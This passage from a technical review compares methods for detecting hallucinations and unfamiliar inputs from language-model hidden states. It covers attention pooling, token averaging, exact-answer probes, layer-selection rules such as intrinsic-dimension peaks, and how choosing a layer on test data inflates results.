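$$a_t = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}h_t)}{\sum_{r=1}^{T}\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}h_r)},$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along $w$. Take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. In an ID text, the products $w^{\top}h_t$ are 2 and −2, so the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of the products is 1.93. In an OOD text, both products are 0, so their weighted average is also 0. The two kinds of text now have different scores.

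AP-OOD uses many such vectors, called heads. For head $j$, let $\tilde{h}_j$ be the attention-weighted average of the text's tokens and $\mu_j$ the same kind of average over all the tokens in the reference data. The text's squared distance from the reference data is

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(w_j^{\top}\tilde{h}_j - w_j^{\top}\mu_j\right)^2.$$

When $\beta = 0$, all the tokens get equal weight and $\tilde{h}_j$ is the ordinary average $\bar{h}$. If there are also as many heads as features, the sum becomes

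$$(\bar{h}-\mu)^{\top}\Big(\sum_j w_j w_j^{\top}\Big)(\bar{h}-\mu),$$

which is a Mahalanobis distance if the matrix in the middle equals $\Sigma^{-1}$. The derivation assumes that all the reference texts have the same length. Otherwise, pooling all their tokens together gives long texts more influence on $\mu$ than short ones.

Training reduces the average distance of the reference texts, with a penalty that stops the vectors $w_j$ from shrinking to zero. It needs no OOD examples, but Hofmann and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of heads by testing detection on a validation set of general web text, so the method still depends partly on outside data.

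### How much does attention pooling help?

The summarization test uses the same setup as Ren and colleagues, with BBC articles as the reference data. The table compares AP-OOD with the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average, using the input embeddings for both. For FPR95, in-distribution inputs are the positive class.

| OOD data | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, AP-OOD | FPR95, plain average | FPR95, AP-OOD |
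|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 68.95 | 97.48 | 92.16 | 12.88 |
| Newsroom | 86.40 | 98.54 | 64.02 | 5.78 |
| Reddit stories | 98.64 | 99.88 | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| Chat dialogues | 99.77 | 99.76 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 88.44 | 98.91 | 39.69 | 4.67 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on the two near shifts. The abstract reports a smaller reduction, from 27.84 to 4.67, because it compares AP-OOD with the best baseline, a small neural network trained on the averages. With output embeddings, the mean FPR95 falls from 41.51 for the plain average to 16.26 for AP-OOD.

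The plain averages must still contain enough information to separate BBC from CNN articles, even though the Mahalanobis distance fails to use it. Hofmann and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these averages, using 10,000 web pages as examples of unfamiliar text, and it reached an FPR95 of 1.81 on CNN/Daily Mail. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 12.88 without the web pages and 0.05 with them.

Varying $\beta$ tests the attention weights more directly. The mean FPR95 on input embeddings falls from 58.64 at $\beta = 0$ to 3.96 at $\beta = 0.25$, then rises gradually to 18.16 at $\beta = 2$, so some concentration on particular tokens helps, but too much is harmful. The result at $\beta = 0$ exaggerates the benefit of this concentration, since an ordinary Mahalanobis distance scores 39.69. The $\beta = 0$ version probably does worse than that partly because it measured only 256 directions among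 1,024 features. The training loss also doesn't force the heads to differ, and at $\beta = 0$ its minimum would put every head on the single direction in which the reference averages vary least.

The toy example can also be solved more simply, without attention, by fitting a Gaussian to separate tokens instead of averages. An ID token at (1, 1) then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1, while an OOD token at (−1, 1) has a distance of 200. Averaging the token distances, as Vazhentsev and colleagues did for hallucinations, would therefore separate the texts. Hofmann and colleagues don't include this baseline. For the toy example, they used a version of attention based on Euclidean distance. On the real summarization inputs, that version had a mean FPR95 of 46.68, worse than the plain average.

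Attention pooling helps much less in translation. The mean FPR95 falls from 80.49 to 75.25 with input embeddings and from 84.28 to 70.37 with output embeddings, where perplexity alone already reaches 77.08. On the outputs for legal text, AP-OOD's AUROC is 57.36, below the plain average's 64.15. The gain may be smaller because the inputs are mostly single sentences, which have fewer tokens to average, though the experiments don't test this.

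All of these models are encoder-decoders. A test on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, used 4chan posts, tweets, annual company reports, medical articles and clinical notes as the OOD data. Averaged over the five, AP-OOD raised AUROC from 67.81 to 86.67 and lowered FPR95 from 76.09 to 55.81. Perplexity, a much simpler score, had an FPR95 of 59.25, so AP-OOD's practical advantage over it was small. On company reports, AP-OOD accepted 91% of the OOD texts, slightly more than the plain average did.

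The researchers also looked at which tokens in the summaries received the most weight, and found it hard to attribute a summary's unfamiliarity to one or a few tokens. This fits the idea that a shift in the source of a text affects many tokens at once. It also suggests that the method's advantage comes from combining differently weighted averages rather than from finding one revealing word.

### The problem with averaging in a decoder

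Decoders have another problem. Because of the causal mask, early hidden states can't reflect how the text ends. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, illustrate this with three sentences:

- "She loves summer but dislikes the heat"
- "She loves summer for the warm evenings"
- "Summer is her favorite but not the temp."

The first and third sentences have similar meanings. But in a decoder, the hidden states for "She loves summer" are identical in the first two sentences, because they don't depend on the words that follow. Averaging over them makes the first two sentences look more alike than they should.

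To address this, the researchers give the model the text twice and average only the second copy, whose early tokens can attend to the whole first copy. This method, called echo embeddings, doubles the input length and the compute needed to process it.

The table shows average scores for several embeddings from Mistral-7B on a benchmark of tasks such as search, clustering and similarity judgements. Higher is better. The untrained model was tested on only part of the benchmark, so its scores aren't comparable with those after training.

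| Embedding | Mean of tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Without further training | 45.88 | 32.52 |
| Without further training, text repeated | 55.07 | 36.60 |
| Trained for similarity | 62.96 | 63.98 |
| Trained for similarity, text repeated | 64.22 | 64.68 |

Repeating the text raises the averaged embedding's score by nine points without training, which supports the objection to plain averages. But although the last token can attend to the whole text, its embedding does much worse than the plain average before training. Springer and colleagues suggest that it depends too much on the words nearest the end. In an artificial test, adding one random token to each text made last-token embeddings fail, while averages of repeated texts remained reliable.

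A prompt can also improve the last-token embedding. When the prompt asked the model to summarize the text in one word, this embedding scored 54.96 without training, about the same as averaging the token embeddings of a repeated text. A poor result for a last-token embedding may therefore be due more to where the text stopped than to a limit on how much information one hidden state can hold.

For hallucination detection, the causal mask limits $k$ in the earlier calculation. If an error first appears at token 95 of a 100-token answer, at most six hidden states can reflect it. Averaging would need more than ten such states to beat reading a single token, even with independent noise.

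### Averages over generated tokens

Wang, Isola and Cheung cite eight papers, including *LLM2Vec* (2024) and one by Springer and colleagues, for the finding that a decoder's averages perform poorly without modification. Springer and colleagues studied text supplied to a model, and Wang, Isola and Cheung ask whether the finding also holds for text the model generates itself.

They prompted Qwen3-14B with 1,024 image captions, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and had it generate 128 tokens per caption. They compared the similarities among the captions' embeddings with the similarities among the corresponding images, as measured by a separate vision model. The alignment score is about 0 if the two sets of similarities are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

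| Final-layer embedding | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Average of the prompt tokens | 0.184 |
| Best single generated token | 0.291 |
| Attention-weighted average of generated tokens | 0.293 |
| Maximum of each feature over generated tokens | 0.351 |
| Average of generated tokens | 0.410 |

Averaging the generated tokens works better than reading any single one, even the best position chosen with hindsight. Averaging the prompt tokens only does about as well as reading a token near the end of the prompt. The plain average also beats attention pooling in this test. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite with AP-OOD, but AP-OOD learns its weights specifically for detection, while this test took them from attention.

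Different parts of the generated text seem to contribute different information. Mixtures of the averages from the first, middle and last thirds of the text had higher alignment than any third alone. The same pattern appeared with mathematics problems, difficult science questions and protein descriptions.

They also argue that noise reduction alone can't explain the benefit of averaging. Adding random noise to the averages lowered alignment when captions were paired with their own images, but not when the pairs were shuffled. This shows that averaging doesn't raise the score for unrelated data, but it doesn't rule out noise reduction as the cause of the benefit. If every token carried the same signal plus independent noise, adding noise back to the average would also lower alignment. This is the $k = T$ case in the earlier calculation, where averaging helps most.

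The study measured how well embeddings capture meaning and didn't test whether they can detect errors. Even for mathematics, the score measures whether problems with similar solutions have similar embeddings. Wang, Isola and Cheung note that it doesn't measure whether any particular answer is correct.

One of their observations comes closer to error detection. They had Qwen3 process text that another model, OLMo3, had written about the same captions. As they added more tokens to the running average, its alignment rose and then fell. They suggest that later tokens introduced claims that conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned, such as OLMo3's statement that Dublin's Poolbeg power station is in Canada. Testing this explanation would require labelling the claims and comparing the effects of true and false ones.

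### Reading the exact answer

A detector could avoid dilution by reading the exact-answer tokens, which *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) defines as the tokens whose modification would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford".

The researchers let four models write answers of any length to questions from ten datasets. They counted any error as a hallucination and usually labelled answers by comparing them with a reference answer. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at different positions, using separate validation data to choose the best layer for each position. The table gives AUROC for two instruction-tuned models. Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes when working out whom a pronoun refers to.

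| Token read by the probe | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact-answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact-answer token performs best in every comparison, scoring 0.02 to 0.18 higher than the last token. However, the signal is already strong at the end of the question. It weakens as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and rises again towards the end of the response.

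The main comparison doesn't include a probe on averaged hidden states, so it doesn't show how much better reading the exact answer is than averaging. In Su and colleagues' MIND experiment, the last token slightly outperformed the average, which is weak evidence that the exact answer would too.

Locating the answer also helps detectors that don't use hidden states. One simple detector uses the lowest logit (a token's raw score before conversion to a probability) among the generated tokens. On mathematics with Llama 3, restricting this score to the exact-answer tokens raised its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.89. Part of the advantage therefore comes from knowing which tokens to examine.

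Orgad and colleagues locate the answer in a response by prompting an instruction-tuned model with a few examples to extract it, rather than by testing which changes would make the answer wrong. A deployed detector would need this extra step for every response, and if the extraction failed, the probe would read the wrong words. The approach also suits questions with short, definite answers better than essays or summaries, which may contain many claims. Reading the end of the first sentence would avoid the extraction step.

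Reading the right token also doesn't make a probe generalize across tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, most of the scores were above 0.5, but few were better than the lowest-logit score, which needs no training. Those few were mostly for pairs of similar tasks, such as two datasets of factual questions.

Even this overstates how well the probes transfer. The researchers reported whichever was larger, the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 would count as 0.7, although it usually ranks correct and wrong answers in the wrong order. The researchers also chose the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset, which someone facing a new task couldn't do.

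### Finding the affected token automatically

A detector could instead score every token and use the highest score, but some unaffected token will usually score high by chance. Among 100 independent, normally distributed noise values, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the detector will usually miss an error that shifts one token by only one standard deviation. If the shift is five standard deviations, the maximum has an AUROC of about 0.99, compared with 0.64 for the average.

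Training can make the affected tokens stand out more. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) uses multiple-instance learning to train on answers labeled correct or incorrect as a whole, without labels for individual tokens. During training, the method picks the most representative tokens from wrong answers and the most hallucination-like tokens from correct ones. It learns to select and classify tokens at the same time, so nobody has to mark which tokens contain the exact answer.

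Training on misleading tokens from correct answers directly addresses tokens that score high by chance. It still requires labels for whole answers, and the selected tokens may reflect quirks of the training data, such as a phrase that happens to occur in many wrong answers.

### What gets into the average by mistake

An average can also fail because it includes tokens that it shouldn't. Models usually process texts in batches, and software adds padding tokens to the shorter texts so that all of them have the same length. These padding tokens have hidden states too. The text "The bank eroded" had an average of (3, 2) in the earlier example. If two padding tokens with the vector (0, 12) enter the calculation, the average becomes (1.8, 6). The same text would get another embedding in a batch that needed less padding. The correct average uses a mask $m_t$ that is 1 for real tokens and 0 for padding:

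$$\bar{h} = \frac{\sum_t m_t h_t}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

Padding is at least as big a risk for last-token embeddings as for averaged ones. If the padding comes after the text, code that reads the final position will read a padding token instead of the text's last token.

Including prompt tokens in the average dilutes the signal from the answer. Suppose a 100-token answer follows a 900-token question and source passage. Averaging all 1,000 tokens raises the break-even point from 10 affected tokens to about 32, even with independent noise. If every prompt is identical, its hidden states are the same each time and add no noise, so a probe can largely compensate. Different questions add variation unrelated to whether the answer is true.

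The first token of a decoder's input can cause a larger distortion. In many decoders, a few features of that token's hidden state, called massive activations, are far larger than at ordinary tokens. Suppose one feature is 1,000 at the first token and 1 at all the others. Its average is about 11 in a 100-token text and about 21 in a 50-token text. Cosine similarity between such averages would depend mostly on this one feature, making unrelated texts look alike.

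The average also depends on the length of the text. Many models begin every input with the same special token, whose hidden state is always the same because of the causal mask. This token contributes a fixed vector divided by $T$ to the average. If the reference texts all have between 95 and 105 tokens, the feature in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a 50-token text would be more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. A Mahalanobis detector would flag it as extremely unfamiliar, regardless of its content.

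Leaving out the first token removes this problem, and averaging only the answer's tokens automatically leaves it out. Wang, Isola and Cheung average only generated tokens and cap each embedding's most extreme features before comparing embeddings. They found that spikes in alignment tended to coincide with larger hidden states even among generated tokens, so a few tokens could still influence a plain average more than others.

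## Which layer best reveals a hallucination, and can it be chosen in advance?

Every token has a separate hidden state at each layer, so a researcher has to choose a layer as well as a token. Intermediate layers usually reveal hallucinations better than the final layer, even though the model's output comes from the final layer. The best layer varies with the model and the data. Finding it by trying every layer on the test set makes the detector look better than it is.

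### Why intermediate layers often beat the last one

Intermediate layers also do well at tasks unrelated to truth. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed text embeddings at every layer of several models and tested them on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through. The models included decoders, BERT, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

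One proposed reason that intermediate layers can beat the final one is that the middle of the network compresses its hidden states, discarding noise and keeping useful structure. Skean and colleagues found strong compression in the middle of decoders, while BERT's hidden states change much less. Yet BERT's intermediate layers also beat its final one, so strong compression doesn't seem to be necessary.

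Another explanation is that representations become more abstract, with early layers mostly representing words and middle layers representing meaning. A third is that the last layers lose information. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) suggest that intermediate hidden states contain signs of the model's confidence, which the last few layers drop because predicting the next token doesn't require them.

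Loss of information can explain only the decline in the last layers. The hidden states of all the tokens at one layer determine those at the next, so later layers can't add information about the text. If a probe does better at layer 15 than at layer 5, the layers in between must have made the information easier to read or moved it to the token the probe uses.

An image experiment in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* fits the idea that a model's last layers specialize in the task it was trained for. The researchers used each layer of a vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, to classify other photographs. Accuracy rose all the way to the final layer. The new task closely resembled the original one, whereas judging whether an answer is true is quite different from predicting the next token.

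None of the 32 tasks in *Layer by Layer* tests whether a statement is true. The paper describes seven measures of embedding quality, and the layer-selection study tried two of them, effective rank and curvature, to find the best layer for detecting hallucinations. It didn't try the other five: two kinds of entropy and three measures of how stable an embedding is under small changes to the text, such as swapped characters.

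### Where the best layer falls

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a separate detector at each layer of three models, using the WebQuestions dataset. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* did the same for three sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions), reading the second-to-last token of each answer. The table gives the best layer for each model. For the Qwen3 models, this is the median of the best layers on the three datasets.

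| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | about 14 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | about 20 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | about 28 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 57 | 0.89 |

The middle layer would therefore be a poor choice for most of these models. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* proposes counting from the end instead, since the best layers of the three Qwen3 models were 9, 11 and 7 layers from the last. But this rule does not hold across datasets. The best layer's median distance from the end was 15 layers on TriviaQA, 9 on GSM8K and 3 on MedQA.

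The paper's main contribution is a method that changes what a layer contains by inserting a few extra vectors into the model's input. It trains these vectors together with a linear probe and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Attention then mixes the vectors into the tokens that follow, which can make an error easier to detect. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 8B, an ordinary linear probe at the layer that did best on validation data had an AUROC of 0.762, and this method raised it to 0.856. It improved on the linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and made no reliable difference in the ninth. Training is much slower, taking about 85 minutes on one GPU for the TriviaQA example, because every training step has to run the language model.

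### Rules for choosing a layer

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* examines whether a simple measurement can identify a good layer. The researchers trained a small neural network on the last token's hidden state at every layer. They started with two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and later added a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning and two smaller Llama models.

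The best layer for detecting hallucinations was always an intermediate one, but its position varied a lot between datasets and models. The models answered questions from CoQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, and summarized documents from HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly or another language model judged it correct. An automatic consistency checker labelled the summaries. Each question dataset had 9,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and at least 7,405 test examples.

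The study compares six existing criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Which layer it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | How evenly the embeddings vary across directions | Highest |
| Curvature | How sharply the path from one token to the next turns | Lowest |
| Validation loss | The trained probe's error on validation examples | Lowest |
| Relative gradient norm | The length of the probe's gradient divided by the length of its weights | Highest |
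| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | How consistent the probe's gradients are | Highest |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many coordinates the embeddings need | Highest |

Effective rank comes from the singular values of the matrix of embeddings, which measure its size along different directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in their total, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

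Two equal singular values give 2, while values of 9 and 1 give about 1.4, because the second direction hardly matters.

The hidden states of a text's tokens at one layer form a path, and curvature is the average angle between successive steps along it. For example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) has a curvature of 90°, and a straight path has a curvature of zero.

The gradient-based measures depend on how strongly the probe's error responds to small changes in its weights. Their weakness is that a large gradient may mean the layer contains a lot of information the probe can learn from, but it may also mean the probe still fits badly.

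### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe how the embeddings vary. It can be far smaller than the number of features. Points spaced evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single angle locates each point.

The study estimates it with a method called TwoNN, which uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each embedding to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Suppose the embeddings within this small neighbourhood are spread evenly over a surface of dimension $d$. The volume of a ball on that surface is then proportional to its radius raised to the power $d$.

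Given the second neighbour's distance $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within a distance of $r_2/m$ is the smaller ball's share of the volume, $(1/m)^d$. But the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/m$ exactly when $\mu$ is at least $m$, so

$$P(\mu \ge m) = m^{-d}, \qquad -\log P(\mu \ge m) = d \log m.$$

If we plot the left side of the second equation against $\log m$ for real data, the points should lie near a straight line with slope $d$. The study fits this line. A simpler estimate uses the fact that $\log \mu$ has an average of $1/d$:

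$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}.$$

If the second neighbours of four embeddings are 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6 times as far away as the first, the logarithms of these ratios add up to 1.01, and the estimated dimension is 4/1.01, or about 4. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, it is typically only 1.07 times as far away, because a ball with a slightly larger radius has much more volume.

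### The first effective peak

The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension was a poor choice on several datasets. The researchers found that the dimension often peaks twice, first at an intermediate layer and again near the output. The later peak is usually higher, but the probe does worse there. Their rule, FEPoID (first effective peak of intrinsic dimension), therefore uses the earlier peak.

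The rule goes through the peaks from the first layer to the last, looking up to $w$ layers beyond each one. It rejects a peak at layer $\ell$ if the dimension is higher at layer $\ell + w$ than at $\ell$ and rises at every step from $\ell + 1$ to $\ell + w$. It chooses the first peak it doesn't reject, or the earliest peak if it rejects them all.

Here is an invented curve for a model with ten layers:

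| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 16 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 5 and 9. With $w = 3$, the rule rejects layer 2 as a minor bump because the dimension after it rises from 10 to 12 to 15, exceeding layer 2's 11. Layer 5 has a dimension of 15 and layer 8 has only 13, so the rule selects layer 5 and stops searching. Picking the highest dimension would have given layer 9.

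With $w = 4$, the rule would choose layer 2 instead, because the fall from 15 to 14 at layer 6 interrupts the rise. A larger $w$ can therefore make the rule less likely to reject an early bump. The study uses $w = 7$ for its larger models, where a rejection normally requires six increases in a row. The reported results change little with $w$, so real curves may have few misleading early bumps, but the curve is still worth checking when applying the rule to a new model.

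### How well does the rule work?

The table shows the probe's average AUROC at the layer each criterion selects. "Questions" covers the five question datasets, and "summaries" covers the other two.

| Criterion | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
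| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

The rule has the best average in every column, but on questions it beats validation loss by only 0.0003 with Llama and 0.007 with Mistral. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, validation loss does slightly better, at 0.711 to 0.706. The case for the rule is stronger on summaries, where it beats validation loss by 0.06 with Mistral.

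The paper's own timings cast doubt on its claim that evaluating every layer takes too much computation to be practical. With the hidden states already saved, training and validating probes at all 32 layers of Llama took about 30 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for computing the intrinsic dimensions. The rule needs no labels, but training the probe does, so anyone who can use the chosen layer could also validate the others. The paper also doesn't test choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on the validation data. That layer might beat the one with the lowest loss, because loss penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low even when the ranking is right.

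The study plots the gap between the layer the rule chooses and the best possible layer, and describes it as small. A separate experiment with linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B compared the chosen layer with the three layers on each side. On all five question datasets, the chosen layer was within 0.003 of the best of the seven. A much better layer could still exist outside that range.

AUROC also varies surprisingly between neighbouring layers. On PsiLoQA, it is 0.885 at the chosen layer, 0.792 at the next and 0.856 at the one after. Information doesn't usually vanish in one layer and return in the next, and with 8,103 test answers, sampling error is too small to explain such a drop. It may come from random variation in how each layer's probe trained, in which case the choice of "best layer" is partly due to chance.

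The researchers believe that the earlier peak marks the layers where abstract meaning is concentrated, while the later one reflects the return of surface details needed to predict the next word. They tested whether probes could detect sentences in which a random noun or verb had replaced the original. The probes scored 0.825 at the chosen layer and between 0.817 and 0.823 at its neighbours. When sorting news articles by topic, they scored between 0.983 and 0.984 at all seven layers. Such small differences hardly single out one layer, and a test of the theory would also have to include the later peak.

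### Intrinsic dimension as a score for single answers

An earlier method uses intrinsic dimension as the hallucination score itself. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) estimate the dimension separately around each answer's last-token embedding. They expect false answers to have higher values because such answers mix the patterns of the human-written prompt with those of the model's own text.

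If $Q_1, \dots, Q_T$ are the distances from an answer to its $T$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the basic estimate is

$$m = \frac{T-1}{\sum_{j<T}\left(\log Q_T - \log Q_j\right)}.$$

Neighbours at distances of 2, 3 and 4 give a dimension of about 2, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 13. The experiments used 500 neighbours, and the best version also corrected for uneven density.

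This version reads the layer just after the one with the highest total dimension. On four question-answering datasets with Llama 2 7B, it had an average AUROC of 0.746 without example questions in the prompt, compared with 0.694 for semantic entropy, which compares sampled answers. Yin and colleagues moved to the next layer after seeing that detection on their own data peaked a layer or two later than dimension did, so the rule needed a test on other data.

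In the layer-selection study, local intrinsic dimension scored 0.499 with Llama and 0.497 with Mistral on TriviaQA, where Yin and colleagues had reported 0.771. The models and labelling rules differ, so this isn't an exact replication, but a detector that falls to chance on newer models isn't dependable. The result doesn't count against FEPoID, which uses intrinsic dimension only to compare layers and detects hallucinations with a trained probe.

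### Reading the end of the first sentence

Token position mattered more in the study than the choice between the two best criteria. Models often answer in their first sentence and then continue, so the last token comes at the end of this extra text. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then described both men as American and concluded that the answer was yes.

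The proposed remedy is to cut each answer after its first sentence and read the last token there. A simple program finds the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, an abbreviation or someone's initials. The table shows the average AUROC on the five question datasets before and after the cut. Predictive entropy measures how unlikely the model's sampled answers are under its own probabilities.

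| Detector | Llama, full answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, full answer | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the first effective peak | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |

The probe gains 0.15 with Llama and less than 0.02 with Mistral. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, while Llama often continues until it reaches the 30-token limit, so much of the apparent difference between the two models came from when they stopped writing. If the graders saw only the shortened answers, some of Llama's gain may also come from clearer labels, because an answer that says both "no" and "yes" is hard to grade.

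The cut barely changed the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings at the chosen layers, even though it made correct and wrong answers much easier to separate. Intrinsic dimension may help compare layers at one position, but it evidently doesn't measure how much a hidden state reveals about errors.

The rule suits short factual questions. In a long answer it would miss any mistake after the first sentence, and in a step-by-step solution the first sentence may come well before the answer. The study's summarization tests used complete summaries, so they provide no evidence for applying the rule to summaries.

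### Reading the question instead

Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector can estimate whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model generates an answer. A small transformer makes this estimate from the hidden states of the question's tokens at one layer. A system could then send risky questions straight to a stronger model. GPT-4o produced the training labels by comparing the model's answers with reference answers.

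With Qwen2.5 7B, the question alone gave AUROCs of 0.822 to 0.873 on four datasets, and adding the answer's tokens raised the range to 0.871–0.940. The question can reveal that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to catch reasoning errors or falsehoods learned from training data.

### Combining layers instead of choosing one

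A detector can avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe at each layer and averages the probes' logits (their raw scores). The probes read the last token of the prompt, so this method also works before the model answers.

Suppose every layer separates true from false equally well, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging $m$ layers then multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by

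$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ as $m$ grows. With a correlation of 0.9, even a very deep network gains only about 5%, while a correlation of 0.6 allows a gain of 29%. The benefit depends on how differently the layers err, and adding more layers that make the same mistakes doesn't help.

Guo and colleagues compared the average with a single layer that they chose using only the training data. The average did better in all 18 combinations of six models and three datasets of true and false statements. It improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 3% to 27% and raised the mean AUROC from 0.875 to 0.897.

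The choice of single layer was often unstable. On one dataset with Qwen2.5 7B, the selected layer was different in each of five rounds of cross-validation. The comparison may also somewhat understate how well single layers can perform, because the same training examples were used to fit the probes and to choose between them, which can favour a layer whose probe has overfitted.

Learning a weight for each layer added almost nothing over the plain average. Weights based on the covariance between layers gave a mean AUROC of 0.896. With only a sixteenth of the training data, they did worse than the plain average in every test, by up to 9 points, unless the researchers applied shrinkage. Unlike the plain average, these weights require estimating 528 variances and covariances for a model with 32 layers.

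All 18 comparisons used ready-made statements. On TruthfulQA, where the models wrote their own answers, HalluTracer's AUROC ranged from 0.712 to 0.810 and was the highest of the methods tested for five of the six models. Guo and colleagues don't report how well a single layer would have done there.

Other results on combining layers are less encouraging. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that combining many layers improved only slightly on the best single layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The best single layer is harder to beat than one chosen in advance, though, so the two findings are compatible. *PARALLAX* (2026) combines four layers, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, and reports an AUROC 0.017 higher than the best of them alone. The researchers fixed these depths before seeing any results and used them for all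 twelve models.

A detector can also combine only the useful features from several layers. *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis* (2025) uses the weights of trained probes to pick features and AUROC on validation data to pick layers. It joins the selected features from the first and last steps of generation into one vector for a final classifier. The classifier then uses fewer features, but more of the detector's design depends on labelled data.

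### How choosing a layer inflates the result

Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80. A test on 500 answers, half of them wrong, measures each AUROC with a standard error of about 0.02. If the layers' measurement errors were independent, the highest of the 32 results would typically be about 0.84, which overstates the true value by 0.04. The real inflation is smaller because all the layers are tested on the same answers, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the inflation would be about 0.013, which is still more than the difference between FEPoID and validation loss on the question datasets.

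The main results in *DRIFT* may contain some of this inflation. Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best-performing layer for each combination of method, model and dataset, and they don't describe a separate validation set for choosing it. For Qwen2.5 7B on WebQuestions, the main result is 87.67, which matches the peak of 0.877 in their layer-by-layer comparison. They call the comparison between methods fair because the other methods also got their best layers. But semantic entropy, one of their baselines, has no layer to choose, so it doesn't get this advantage. They were more careful when they tested transfer to new datasets. There they fixed the layer at 19, because tuning it on the target data would defeat the purpose of the test.

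Using separate data for the choice removes the bias. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* chose the linear probe's layer for TriviaQA on 1,000 validation examples and then tested it on 17,944 others. When labelled data are scarce, nested cross-validation makes better use of them:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside for testing.
2. Split the other four parts into training and validation data, train a probe at every layer, and pick the layer that does best on the validation data.
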